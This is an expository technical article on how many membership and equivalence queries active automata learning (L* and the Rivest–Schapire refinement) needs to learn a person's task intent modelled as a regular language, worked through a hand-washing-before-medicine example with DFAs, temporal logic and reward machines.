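# How many questions it takes to learn a person's task intent modelled as a regular language

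## Regular languages, finite automata and the two kinds of question

Active automata learning is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how a program, called the learner, can work out an unknown rule about sequences of events by questioning a teacher who knows the rule. In most applications so far, the teacher has been a machine. For example, engineers send sequences of messages to an implementation of a network protocol and build a model of its behaviour from the replies. The teacher can also be a person who knows which ways of doing a job are acceptable, and the mathematics applies just as well, provided that the person's answers meet certain conditions.

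An assistant, whether a robot or a piece of software, may have to find out which courses of action a person would accept. The person may be unable to write the rule down but can usually look at one course of action and say yes or no. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a service robot whose user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery, with no second pickup in between. A program standing in for the user gave 16 verdicts on single executions and one hint in ordinary language before the learner had the rule. Without the hint, the learner needed 20 verdicts. At half a minute per verdict, a real user would spend eight to ten minutes teaching a rule that fits into one sentence. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, used human participants, who taught a robot to set a dinner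 table partly by demonstrating the task and partly by judging the robot's own attempts. Each judgement takes the person time, so it matters how many a learner needs and how that number grows as the rule gets more complicated.

### Words, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of *k* events that the learner can name. A word is a finite sequence of these events and represents one complete course of action. The empty sequence, which contains no events, also counts as a word. A language is any set of words. A person's intent is modelled here as the language containing every word the person would accept. There are infinitely many words, so the learner cannot check them one at a time and needs a finite description of the language.

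Suppose someone has to give a patient a medicine, and the assistant can name three events, `w` (wash hands), `m` (handle the medicine) and `x` (anything else), so *k* = 3. The intent is "handle the medicine at least once, and never before washing". The person accepts `wm`, `xwxm` and `wmm`. They reject the empty word and `w` because nobody has handled the medicine, and `m` and `mwm` because someone handled it before washing, which a later wash does not undo. They also accept `wxxxm`, whatever the three `x` events were. A stricter carer would want a second wash after some of those events, but that is a different intent, and this alphabet could not express it without splitting `x` into several events. One of the table-setting rules in Shah and colleagues has the same form, requiring the bowl to go on the table at some point but not before the plate.

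The finite description is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, give the standard definition, which has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that assigns to every state and event exactly one next state, an initial state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton starts in the initial state, reads the word event by event and follows the transitions. If it is in an accepting state when the word ends, it accepts the word. The letter *n* stands for the number of states. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it. The washing task has a DFA with four states:

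| State | after `w` | after `m` | after `x` | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not washed (initial) | washed | violated | not washed | no |
| washed | washed | done | washed | no |
| done | done | done | done | yes |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | no |

The automaton's only memory is its current state. The state "washed" does not record how many times anyone washed or what else happened beforehand. The state "violated" is a trap, so once the automaton enters it, every later event leaves it there.

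### When two histories share a state

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s shows why the automaton has four states and whether a cleverer design could use only three. The learning algorithms in this field are based on the same theorem.

A history is the word formed by the events so far. The histories `w` and `wxxw` lead to the same final verdict whatever the person does next, so an automaton does not need to distinguish them. The continuation `m` distinguishes the empty history from `w`, because the person rejects `m` but accepts `wm`. Two histories are equivalent when no continuation distinguishes them, and this relation sorts all possible histories into classes.

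By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes. The number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language, called the minimal DFA, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

To prove this, suppose that a DFA reaches the same state after two different histories. Any continuation then takes it along the same path to the same verdict. So histories that some continuation separates must lead to different states, and no DFA can have fewer states than there are classes. Conversely, we can build a DFA with one state for each class, because an event always leads from a whole class into a single class. If two histories are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same further event `m`, because any continuation that separated the longer histories would, with `m` put in front of it, also separate the original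 ones. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, build the minimal DFA this way and call it the canonical DFA of the language.

For the washing task, let the empty word, `w`, `wm` and `m` stand for the four states. Each of the six pairs has a continuation that separates it:

| Pair of states | Continuation | Verdict from the first | Verdict from the second |
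|---|---|---|---|
| not washed / washed | `m` | `m`: no | `wm`: yes |
| not washed / done | empty word | empty word: no | `wm`: yes |
| not washed / violated | `wm` | `wm`: yes | `mwm`: no |
| washed / done | empty word | `w`: no | `wm`: yes |
| washed / violated | `m` | `wm`: yes | `mm`: no |
| done / violated | empty word | `wm`: yes | `m`: no |

So three states are too few. The states "not washed" and "violated" are hard to tell apart because the person rejects both if the task stops now or after any single further event. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them is `wm`, which has two events. A learner that tried nothing longer than one event would merge the two states and conclude that handling the medicine with dirty hands is acceptable as long as somebody then washes and handles it again.

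Some intents have infinitely many classes. Suppose the person wants exactly as many washes as handlings of the medicine, in any order. Then the histories `w`, `ww`, `www` and so on all belong to different classes, because *n* handlings complete only the one with *n* washes. No finite automaton can keep track of whether the two counts are equal, but one can keep track of whether each count is odd or even. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) uses as its example the words with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s, for which four states are enough.

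The theorem is useful to a learner because it defines states by verdicts alone. A learner cannot inspect the states in a person's head, if such states exist, but it can ask whether the person would accept a given history followed by a given continuation. Mascherbauer and Aichernig describe L*, the classic algorithm in the field, as a systematic search for the classes and for continuations that separate them. Roy and Huang point out that observed verdicts are less directly connected to the structure of a rule when the rule is written in temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about time.

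A learner can prove that two histories belong to different states by finding one continuation that gets a different verdict after each. Unless it knows an upper limit on *n* in advance, it can never be sure from verdicts on single words that it has found every state, because a continuation it has not tried might separate two histories whose verdicts have matched so far.

### The teacher and its two questions

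In 1987 Dana Angluin proposed the minimally adequate teacher, the model of teaching that the field still uses. The teacher knows a target regular language. The learner starts out knowing only the alphabet and can ask two kinds of question, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines for sets of any kind.

A membership query asks whether one word belongs to the target language. For a person, this means judging one course of action. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask this of an expert, but saw a practical problem because the learner has to produce the case to be judged. A program can easily write out `xwxm`, but it may have much more trouble creating an X-ray of a possible tumour that shows exactly the features in question.

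In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole automaton, its hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the target language. The teacher either says yes, which ends the process, or returns a counterexample, a word on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. For example, the earlier learner that merged "not washed" with "violated" has a three-state hypothesis that accepts any word in which a wash comes somewhere before a handling of the medicine. The teacher can answer with `mwm`, which the hypothesis accepts and the person rejects. From that word the learner can discover that the continuation `wm` separates the empty history from `m`, and so add the fourth state. In other cases the counterexample is a word that the person accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

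In this example `mwm` is the shortest counterexample, but the teacher does not have to choose it. Fifty `x` events followed by `mwm` would be an equally honest answer. Angluin leaves the choice entirely open and requires a learning method to succeed whatever counterexample comes back. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, treats learning as a game between the two parties and draws the consequence that one target has many adequate teachers, which differ in the counterexamples they pick. A guarantee about the learner has to hold against all of them, including one that is truthful and as unhelpful as the rules allow. That is why the length of the longest counterexample enters the theory as a quantity of its own, written *m*. (The italic *m* is a number and has nothing to do with the event `m`.)

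The equivalence query relies on the teacher to meet two conditions, which Mascherbauer and Aichernig separate in their computer-checked proof about L*. The first is that every counterexample is genuine. If the teacher's answers fit some regular language, this is enough to guarantee that L* stops and that its result is no larger than the minimal DFA. The second is that the teacher says yes only to a correct hypothesis; otherwise the result may be wrong. The second condition is surely harder for a person to meet. Someone who glances at the three-state hypothesis, thinks of a few ordinary days on which the carer washed first, and agrees to it has broken only the second condition, but the learner then stops with a rule that accepts `mwm`.

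### What to count

The query complexity of a learning algorithm is the number of questions it asks in the worst case. In *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager define it as a function of *n*, *k* and *m*, taking the worst case over all targets with *n* states and *k* events and all teachers whose longest counterexample has length *m*. They count the two kinds of question separately and leave out the last equivalence query, which is answered yes. Other papers include it, so published figures can differ by one for this reason alone.

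A guessing game from Wissmann shows what such a count measures. The teacher thinks of a whole number, and the learner keeps guessing until it finds the number. After each wrong guess, the teacher says "too high" or "too low". A learner that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on needs *n* + 1 guesses, where *n* is the secret number. A learner that first finds an upper limit by doubling and then repeatedly halves the remaining range needs at most 3 + 2⌊log₂ *n*⌋. If the number is 1,000, the first learner needs 1,001 guesses and the second needs at most 21. Both do so little arithmetic that their computing times would hardly differ.

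The case for counting questions is even stronger when the teacher is a person. A computer does the learner's own bookkeeping for a small automaton in a fraction of a second, while a person takes many times as long to give each answer, and a faster processor will not speed up the person. Researchers who learn models of software reason similarly. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, aim mainly to reduce the number of questions because even a single answer may take substantial resources. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019), a thesis on learning models of real systems, adds that the learner cannot influence how fast the system responds, only what it asks and how often.

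*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) notes that the time to answer a question about a sequence grows in proportion to the sequence's length, so it also counts the total number of events in all the questions, called the symbol complexity. Some researchers add the number of resets to this total, where a reset is a return to the starting point between questions. The table of six pairs above contains verdicts on six different words (the empty word, `w`, `m`, `wm`, `mm` and `mwm`), which take six membership queries and nine events in total. If each word starts with ten extra `x` events, every verdict stays the same and the learner still asks six questions, but the person has to read 69 events.

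A learner can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. Kruger and colleagues cite an algorithm that learns certain machines from one enormously long sequence of inputs and a few equivalence queries, and they conclude that the number of queries is meaningless as a measure of the work involved. The algorithm depends on the machine emitting an output after every input. A person who judges a word only at its end gives a single yes or no, however long the word is, so a learner cannot combine many questions into one in this way. Longer words then only add to the person's work, perhaps more than in proportion to their length, since someone who has forgotten whether anyone washed forty events ago may give the wrong answer.

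Neither measure reflects how much work an equivalence query requires. It counts as one question, like the question about `wm`, but the person must judge an entire rule and, if the rule is wrong, find a word that proves it. Roy and Huang drop it from their method for that reason. It is better to count the two kinds of question separately, because a single total would hide this difference.

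## A person's task intent as a regular language

Modelling a person's intent as a regular language assumes that they have a yes-or-no answer for every word over the alphabet, including words nobody has asked them about. It also assumes that the answer depends only on the word, and that a finite number of states is enough memory to determine it. Finally, the answer must stay the same over time. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) defines the learner's target as a language that is "fixed yet unknown".

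In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) go much further and call formal artifacts "expressive enough to capture the richness of human values". Applying automata learning theory requires only the narrower assumption that a person's intent for one task can be modelled as a regular language.

### Rules that fit

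The washing rule combines an order (wash first) with a prohibition (never handle the medicine unwashed). *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) adds a mistake that can be repaired. A simulated robot moves over a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a recharging tile and never touch lava. If it enters water, it must cross a drying tile before it recharges. Lava leads to a trap, like the state "violated", whereas the robot can leave the state "wet". If the robot may carry on after recharging, the minimal DFA has five states: one for each combination of wet or dry and recharged or not, and one for failure.

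In the paper's example, the user mentions the lava and the recharging but forgets the drying. The model allows for this omission because the language contains what the user would accept, whether or not they thought to say it.

A rule that forgives a mistake can need one fewer state. A more lenient carer might accept `mwm` because the second handling came after a wash. That carer's rule is the three-state automaton that merged "not washed" with "violated".

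### Temporal logic and reward machines

Few people would write a rule as a table of states. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, comes closer to ordinary sentences. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from statements about a single moment, the words "not" and "and", and two temporal operators. "Next φ" holds if there is a following moment and φ holds then. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ". With U for "until" and F for "eventually", the washing task becomes

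`(¬m) U (w ∧ F m)`

In words, nobody handles the medicine until a wash, and somebody handles it after that wash. LTLf applies only to sequences with at least one event, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) points out, so whether the language includes the empty word must be stated separately.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, but some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. Suppose the only events are flicking a light switch and doing something else, and the person wants the lamp left as it was, so the assistant must flick the switch an even number of times. A two-state DFA can express this requirement, but no LTLf formula can. De Giacomo and Vardi give a similar example, the set of sequences of even length, and propose a logic called LDLf that expresses exactly the languages that DFAs recognize.

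A reward machine is a finite automaton whose transitions emit rewards. It is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) translates a formula into a reward machine by building its DFA and then attaching a reward to every transition into an accepting state. For the washing task, this machine would give the reward again at every event after "done", since each longer word is also acceptable. In the paper's example of a robot that delivers coffee, the formula has an extra clause so that the reward comes only once. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express everything that LTLf and regular expressions can. They can also give different amounts of reward for different outcomes.

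### Why a reward on the current state is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Camacho and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door. The reward should come when the door closes, but only if the earlier steps happened, and the state of the kitchen may not show whether they did.

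The washing task allows a short proof. Suppose the state of the world does not record whether anyone has washed, so `w` always earns the same reward *r*(w) and `m` always earns *r*(m). Suppose also that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. The person accepts only `wm` out of the four two-event words made of `w` and `m`, so `wm` should earn the most.

- To beat `ww`, the sum *r*(w) + γ*r*(m) must exceed *r*(w) + γ*r*(w), so *r*(m) must be larger than *r*(w).
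- To beat `mw`, the sum *r*(w) + γ*r*(m) must exceed *r*(m) + γ*r*(w), so *r*(w) must be larger than *r*(m).

No pair of numbers does both. Without discounting (γ = 1), `wm` and `mw` earn the same total, so the reward fails there too.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, for each of three types of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. The three types are a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. For example, the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid makes four policies acceptable. If a reward makes both "always north" and "always east" optimal, then north and east are both best actions in every cell, so a policy that turns a corner is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian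 Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal set for some reward, which is that the set must contain every way of combining the best actions in the individual states.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets.

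Their tasks are mostly about policies, though, while an intent in the automata model is a set of words. The result also depends on what counts as a state, because the restriction applies to rewards that are Markov in the same state space, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains. For example, a six-state automaton can track "always move in the same direction", with one state for "no move yet", one for each of the four directions and one for "violated". Once the learner's state includes the automaton's state, a penalty for entering "violated" is an ordinary Markov reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues rely on this in *Reward Machines* (2020) when they train agents on pairs of a world state and a machine state.

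### Cases that strain the model

**As many cups as guests.** This rule is not regular if the number of guests has no limit, for the same reason that requiring equal numbers of washes and handlings is not. A truthful teacher would have a counterexample to every automaton the learner proposed. In a real house the number of guests is limited, so a DFA with enough states can represent the rule. If at most *N* guests can be waiting for a cup, and nobody may put out a cup before its guest arrives, the DFA needs *N* + 1 states for the number of missing cups and one for violations, which makes 14 states when *N* is 12. This is clumsy, because nothing in a DFA connects "seven missing" with "eight missing", and the learner has to discover each state separately.

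Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines cannot do unbounded counting without an external memory. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, add memory by building their machines on a monitoring language that has its own. A bound stated in terms of DFA states does not carry over to this different formalism.

**Degrees of satisfaction.** A DFA can only accept or reject a word. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) suggests labelling each state with one of several ordered classes, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. Suppose a carer rates `wm` as good, `mwm` as tolerable and `m` as bad. The machine then needs six states instead of four, because it has to keep track of an early mistake even after a later wash. There is one state each for the empty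 word, `w`, `wm`, `m`, `mw` and `mwm`.

Any finite number of grades fits the model in this way. A grade with no upper limit, such as the total delay in minutes, does not fit, although a reward machine can give a fixed penalty for every `x` and let the total grow. Ordinary reward machines give only fixed rewards, so a reward that varies by chance needs the extension in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025).

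**Trade-offs between goals.** Camacho and colleagues give each formula a number and add up the numbers of the formulas that hold. Their machine runs all the DFAs side by side, so it has at most as many states as the product of the DFAs' sizes. Ten goals with four-state DFAs could need 4¹⁰ states, just over a million. A machine of the same size can also rank the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no outcomes in any order the person likes, including orders that addition can't produce.

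Modelling intent as a regular language fails when a person's judgement of a sequence of events depends on what else was possible. Someone who wants the cheaper of two trains accepts the nine o'clock on some days and rejects it on others, so their intent is a language only if the events include the prices. The model also cannot express a requirement about probability, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because any one sequence of throws is acceptable by itself. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* mentions this example, which no Markov reward can single out either.

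A task may have no last event, as when a night nurse must keep checking on a patient. If the rule is a prohibition, a DFA still works, because any violation shows after finitely many events. A rule that requires checking forever is harder, because no finite history violates it. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on finite sequences, the LTLf formula "always eventually a check" means only that the last event is a check.

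This rule needs an ω-regular language, a set of infinite words that a finite automaton recognises with a different acceptance condition. These languages are harder to learn because, as Fisman explains, the standard automata for the full class do not have one state for each class of histories, a property that DFA learners rely on. Researchers long considered the learning problem open, and the general algorithms in the survey can need more than polynomial effort. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends the finite-trace logics to infinite traces, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates ordinary temporal logic into that extension, so that designers can use DFA tools on the finite-trace parts.

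A reward machine can give rewards during the infinite sequence without evaluating the sequence as a whole. Toro Icarte and colleagues reward a simulated robot for every lap between two points and give the reward machine no terminal state. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines such rewards with ω-regular requirements. The nurse's employer could also set a deadline, such as "at least one check in every ten consecutive events", which is a regular rule with 11 states.

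The model fails if the person's intent changes during the questions, and the learner may not detect the change. Any finite set of verdicts on different words fits some DFA, so a change of mind need not produce a contradiction. Suppose the carer starts out lenient and accepts `mwm`, then reads about infections, becomes strict and rejects `mwxm`. A learner that treats both answers as correct has to conclude that the `x` between the wash and the handling made the second sequence unacceptable, which is a rule the carer never held. But if the change depends on an event in the alphabet, such as a strict rule that applies only after a "fever" event, the intent is fixed and just needs more states.

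### Choosing the events

Before the learner can ask any questions, someone has to define two things, which Camacho and colleagues call the vocabulary and the labelling function. The vocabulary is a set of propositions that name events, such as "got wood". The labelling function takes one step in the world (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the propositions that are true of it.

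Each such set counts as one event, so *p* propositions allow up to 2^*p* events. The office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight propositions, so 256 events are possible, but only nine occur because the agent stands on at most one marked square at a time. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several machines can fit the same task and differ only on sequences the environment never produces. Asking a person about such a sequence probably wastes a question.

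If the alphabet is too coarse, a person's intent can't be modelled as a language at all, regular or not. Suppose `x` covers both reading a letter and emptying a bin, and the carer wants a second wash only after the bin. The carer then accepts `wxm` when `x` was the letter and rejects it when `x` was the bin. No set of acceptable words fits both answers, so the carer seems to the learner to be making mistakes. Giving the bin its own event fixes this, with *k* = 4 and five states. These match the five states of the robot that has to dry off, with dirty hands in place of wet wheels.

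A designer can also move memory out of the automaton and into the labelling function. If the detector reports "handled with clean hands" and "handled with dirty hands" as separate events, the washing task needs only three states, but the detector has to track whether the hands have been washed. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) allows this, since its labelling function takes the sequence of experience so far as input. If the detector reports "task done properly" as an event, the learner has nothing left to ask, because the engineer already had to know the rule to build the detector.

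Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues merge consecutive repeats in their words, so that yellow, yellow, blue becomes yellow, blue. This shortens the words, but the learner can no longer express a rule about how long the robot stays on a colour.

### How many states

Regularity alone is a weak assumption. If every task ends within 20 events, the set of acceptable words is finite, and every finite language is regular. With three possible events, there are about 5.2 billion words up to that length, and a DFA could keep a separate state for each, so the useful assumption is that *n* is small.

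A short formula does not guarantee a small DFA. Take the rule "the tenth event from the end was a wash". Any event could turn out to be the last, so the DFA must record which of the latest ten events were washes, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In the worst case the growth is doubly exponential, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* describes the steps. The formula first becomes an alternating automaton of proportional size, which can follow several paths at once and require all of them to succeed. Converting this into a nondeterministic automaton, which needs only one successful path, may take one state for every set of the alternating automaton's states. Making the result deterministic may then take one state for every set of the nondeterministic automaton's states. A formula of length ℓ can therefore lead to roughly 2^(2^ℓ) states, which is about four billion for ℓ = 5.

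Rules that look backwards need smaller DFAs. One can state the washing task from the point of view of its last event: someone has handled the medicine, and before every handling someone had washed. The DFA for such a formula only has to remember which parts of it hold so far. Its size therefore grows singly exponentially with the length of the formula, although the pure-past logic is exactly as expressive as LTLf, according to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025). The designer has to write the rule in that form from the start, because *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that translating between the two logics is computationally demanding.

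*DeepDFA* (2026) observes that the automata are often quite small in practice, and published robot and gridworld tasks support this. The counts below include the states in which a task ends. The first three are for machines described in the papers, and the other three are for the minimal DFAs for the rules as stated in the papers.

| Task | Source | States |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration | Camacho and colleagues | 4 |
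| Bring coffee and mail to the office, collected in either order | Toro Icarte and colleagues | 5 |
| Run past a series of markers to the last one (simulated cheetah) | Toro Icarte and colleagues | 6 |
| Collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory | Camacho and colleagues | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava, dry off after water | Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | 5 |
| Touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, with the pairs interleaved freely | Toro Icarte and colleagues | 27 |

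The product bound is loose for the wood-and-iron task. The task's formula joins two conditions, "wood, then the factory" and "iron, then the factory", with three states each, which gives nine combinations. Only five distinct states are left, because visiting the factory before the iron arrives doesn't change what remains to be done, which makes several combinations equivalent. In the task with three pairs of colours, the pairs share no events, so all 27 combinations remain distinct.

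Researchers wrote these rules by hand to test learning algorithms, and a rule with hundreds of states would have been tedious to write. The table is therefore better evidence of how many states experimental tasks have than of how many are needed to describe what people want from an assistant at home.

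## How few questions suffice with a perfect teacher

A perfect teacher answers every membership query correctly and returns a counterexample to every wrong hypothesis. With such a teacher, a learner can identify any *n*-state automaton after at most *n* − 1 wrong hypotheses, and the number of membership queries grows roughly with the square of *n*. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which most later algorithms refine.

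### The observation table

L* stores the teacher's answers in a table. Each row belongs to a history `w` and each column to a continuation `m`, and the cell holds the verdict on `wm`, the history followed by the continuation. Histories with different rows must lead to different states, because at least one column separates them. Histories with equal rows might still lead to different states, but the learner treats them as equivalent until it finds a continuation that separates them.

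The upper rows are for the histories in a set *S*, which the learner uses to represent states. The lower rows are for the histories that extend a member of *S* by one event, and show where each transition leads. The columns are for a set *E* of continuations. At the start, *S* and *E* each contain only the empty word, so the table has one column, one upper row and *k* lower rows.

Before L* builds a hypothesis, it checks that the table has two properties:

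- **Closedness.** Every lower row must be equal to some upper row. If one isn't, its history leads to a state that has no representative yet. The learner moves that history into *S* and adds its one-event extensions as lower rows.
- **Consistency.** If two upper histories have equal rows, their rows must stay equal when the same event follows both. Suppose *s* and *t* have equal rows, but after the event *a* their rows differ in column *e*. Then *a* followed by *e* is a continuation that separates *s* from *t*, and the learner adds it as a new column.

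Each repair leaves empty cells, which the learner fills by asking membership queries. It then checks again, until the table has both properties.

The hypothesis has one state for each different upper row. Its initial state is the row of the empty word, and a state is accepting if its cell in the empty-word column is a yes. The event *a* leads from the row of *s* to the row of *sa*. Closedness guarantees that the row of *sa* is one of the states, and by consistency it is the same for every upper word *s* with the same row.

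### L* on the washing task

Assume that the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, and that the learner never asks about a word whose verdict it already knows.

In the first round, the learner asks about the empty word, `w`, `m` and `x`, and the person rejects all four. All the rows are equal, so the table is closed and consistent. The hypothesis has a single state and rejects everything. The person answers with the counterexample `wm`.

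L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to *S*, which now contains the empty word, `w` and `wm`. The person accepts `wmw`, `wmm` and `wmx` and rejects `ww` and `wx`. The empty word and `w` have equal rows, since the person rejects both. But adding `m` to each gives `m`, which the person rejects, and `wm`, which they accept. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds the column `m`:

| Verdict with nothing added | Verdict with `m` added | Histories in *S* | Other histories |
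|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | empty word | `m`, `x` |
| no | yes | `w` | `ww`, `wx` |
| yes | yes | `wm` | `wmw`, `wmm`, `wmx` |

After 12 further membership queries, the table is closed and consistent, and the hypothesis has three states. It merges "violated" with "not washed" because `m` has the same row as the empty word, and the result is the more lenient carer's rule. The stricter person gives `mwm` as a counterexample.

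In the third round, `m`, `mw` and `mwm` enter *S*. The history `m` still has the same row as the empty word, but after a wash the two differ, because `w` followed by `m` is acceptable and `mw` followed by `m` is not. The learner adds the column `wm`, the two-event continuation needed to tell "not washed" from "violated". The rows now fall into four groups:

| Verdicts with nothing, `m` and `wm` added | Histories in *S* | Other histories | State |
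|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, yes | empty word | `x` | not washed |
| no, yes, yes | `w` | `ww`, `wx` | washed |
| yes, yes, yes | `wm` | `wmw`, `wmm`, `wmx` | done |
| no, no, no | `m`, `mw`, `mwm` | `mm`, `mx`, `mww`, `mwx`, `mwmw`, `mwmm`, `mwmx` | violated |

The third hypothesis is the right four-state automaton, and the person says yes. The table has 19 rows and three columns, which makes 57 cells, but many cells refer to the same word. For instance, row `w` with column `m` and the empty word's row with column `wm` both refer to `wm`. The table contains 45 different words. The counterexamples already gave the verdicts on `wm` and `mwm`, so the whole run takes 43 membership queries, in addition to the three equivalence queries.

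### Why every counterexample adds a state

The table has at most *n* different rows, because histories with different rows lead to different states of the minimal DFA. Showing that every counterexample produces at least one new row is therefore enough to bound the number of wrong hypotheses.

Once the learner has added a counterexample and all its prefixes to *S*, the table must be inconsistent. If it were still consistent, the rows of the prefixes would match the old hypothesis's states after every event in the counterexample. They match at the start because the row of the empty word is the hypothesis's initial state. If the row of some prefix matches the hypothesis's current state, that state has an older representative with the same row. By consistency, the prefix and the representative still have equal rows after the next event, so the match continues to the end of the word. The table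 and the hypothesis would then give the same verdict on the counterexample, which is impossible. The column that repairs the inconsistency gives different rows to two histories in *S* that used to share one.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig verify by computer both this argument and Angluin's, which is shorter but relies on a stronger theorem. By that theorem, any automaton that agrees with a closed and consistent table but accepts a different language from the hypothesis has more states than the hypothesis. The next hypothesis agrees with the old table and also classifies the counterexample correctly, so it must have more states.

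Each hypothesis therefore has more states than the one before, starting with at least one and ending with at most *n*. So there are at most *n* hypotheses, and because the last is right, at most *n* − 1 are wrong. The washing task could have needed three counterexamples but needed only two, because `wm` revealed both "washed" and "done".

The same reasoning limits the size of the table. Each of the *n* − 1 counterexamples adds at most *m* words to *S*, where *m* is the length of the longest one. Closing the table adds at most *n* − 1 more. Together with the empty word, *S* has at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) members. Since *S* contains every prefix of its members, each member except the empty word is also a one-event extension of another member, so the table has *k*|*S*| + 1 rows. The learner adds a column only when that produces a new upper row, so there are at most *n* columns. The number of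 cells is then at most

(*k*(*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) + 1) · *n*,

which is of order *kmn*². For the washing task, with *n* = 4, *k* = 3 and *m* = 3, the formula allows 160 cells, while the run above filled 57.

### Finding the one suffix that matters

The third round took 27 of the 43 membership queries. Many of these were unnecessary, because the learner explored the extensions of `m`, `mw` and `mwm` separately even though all three histories lead to the state "violated". Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that a learner can make progress by adding a single suffix of the counterexample as a new column, and that binary search finds this suffix quickly.

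The method builds a series of words from the counterexample. Word *i* replaces the first *i* events with the representative of the state that the hypothesis reaches after them, and keeps the remaining events. Word 0 is the counterexample itself, which the hypothesis gets wrong. When *i* equals the length of the counterexample, only a representative is left, and the hypothesis gets it right because the representative's verdict is in the table. The hypothesis ends in the same state on every word in the series, so its prediction never changes. The teacher's verdict must therefore switch somewhere in the series from disagreeing with the prediction to agreeing with it.

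At the switch, the learner has replaced one more event, *a*, which changes the word from *rav* to *r*′*v*, where *r* and *r*′ are representatives and *v* is the remaining suffix. In the hypothesis, *ra* and *r*′ lead to the same state, but *v* separates them. Once the learner adds *v* as a column, the lower row *ra* differs from every upper row, and closing the table adds the missing state.

To find the switch, the learner asks about the word in the middle of the series. The switch is in the later half if the prediction is still wrong there, and in the earlier half otherwise. Repeated halving takes at most ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ questions. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, reduce the problem to finding two neighbours that differ in a sequence of zeros and ones that begins with 0 and ends with 1. They wanted a simpler formulation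 because the original method is tricky to implement and some researchers had disputed its correctness.

Suppose the person rejects the forgiving hypothesis with `xxxxxmwm` instead of `mwm`. The hypothesis predicts yes for every word in the series:

| Events replaced | Word to check | Person's verdict | Where the switch is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | `xmwm` | no | later |
| 6 of 8 | `wm` | yes (already known) | earlier |
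| 5 of 8 | `mwm` | no | at the sixth event |

The sixth event is `m` and the suffix after it is `wm`, which is the column the learner needs. The search takes two new questions, but with the shorter counterexample `mwm` it takes none, because the learner already knows the verdict on `wm`.

In the washing task, this method uses the same questions as L* in the first two rounds. In the third, it adds only `m` to *S*, and the final table has 13 rows and three columns. The 39 cells cover 31 different words, two of which are the counterexamples, so the method needs 29 membership queries, compared with 43 for L*.

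The worst case improves too. *S* now has at most *n* members, so the table has at most *kn* + 1 rows and *n* columns. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) obtain their bound in the same way, by counting the cells and adding one binary search per counterexample. The total is at most

(*kn* + 1) · *n* + (*n* − 1) · ⌈log₂ *m*⌉,

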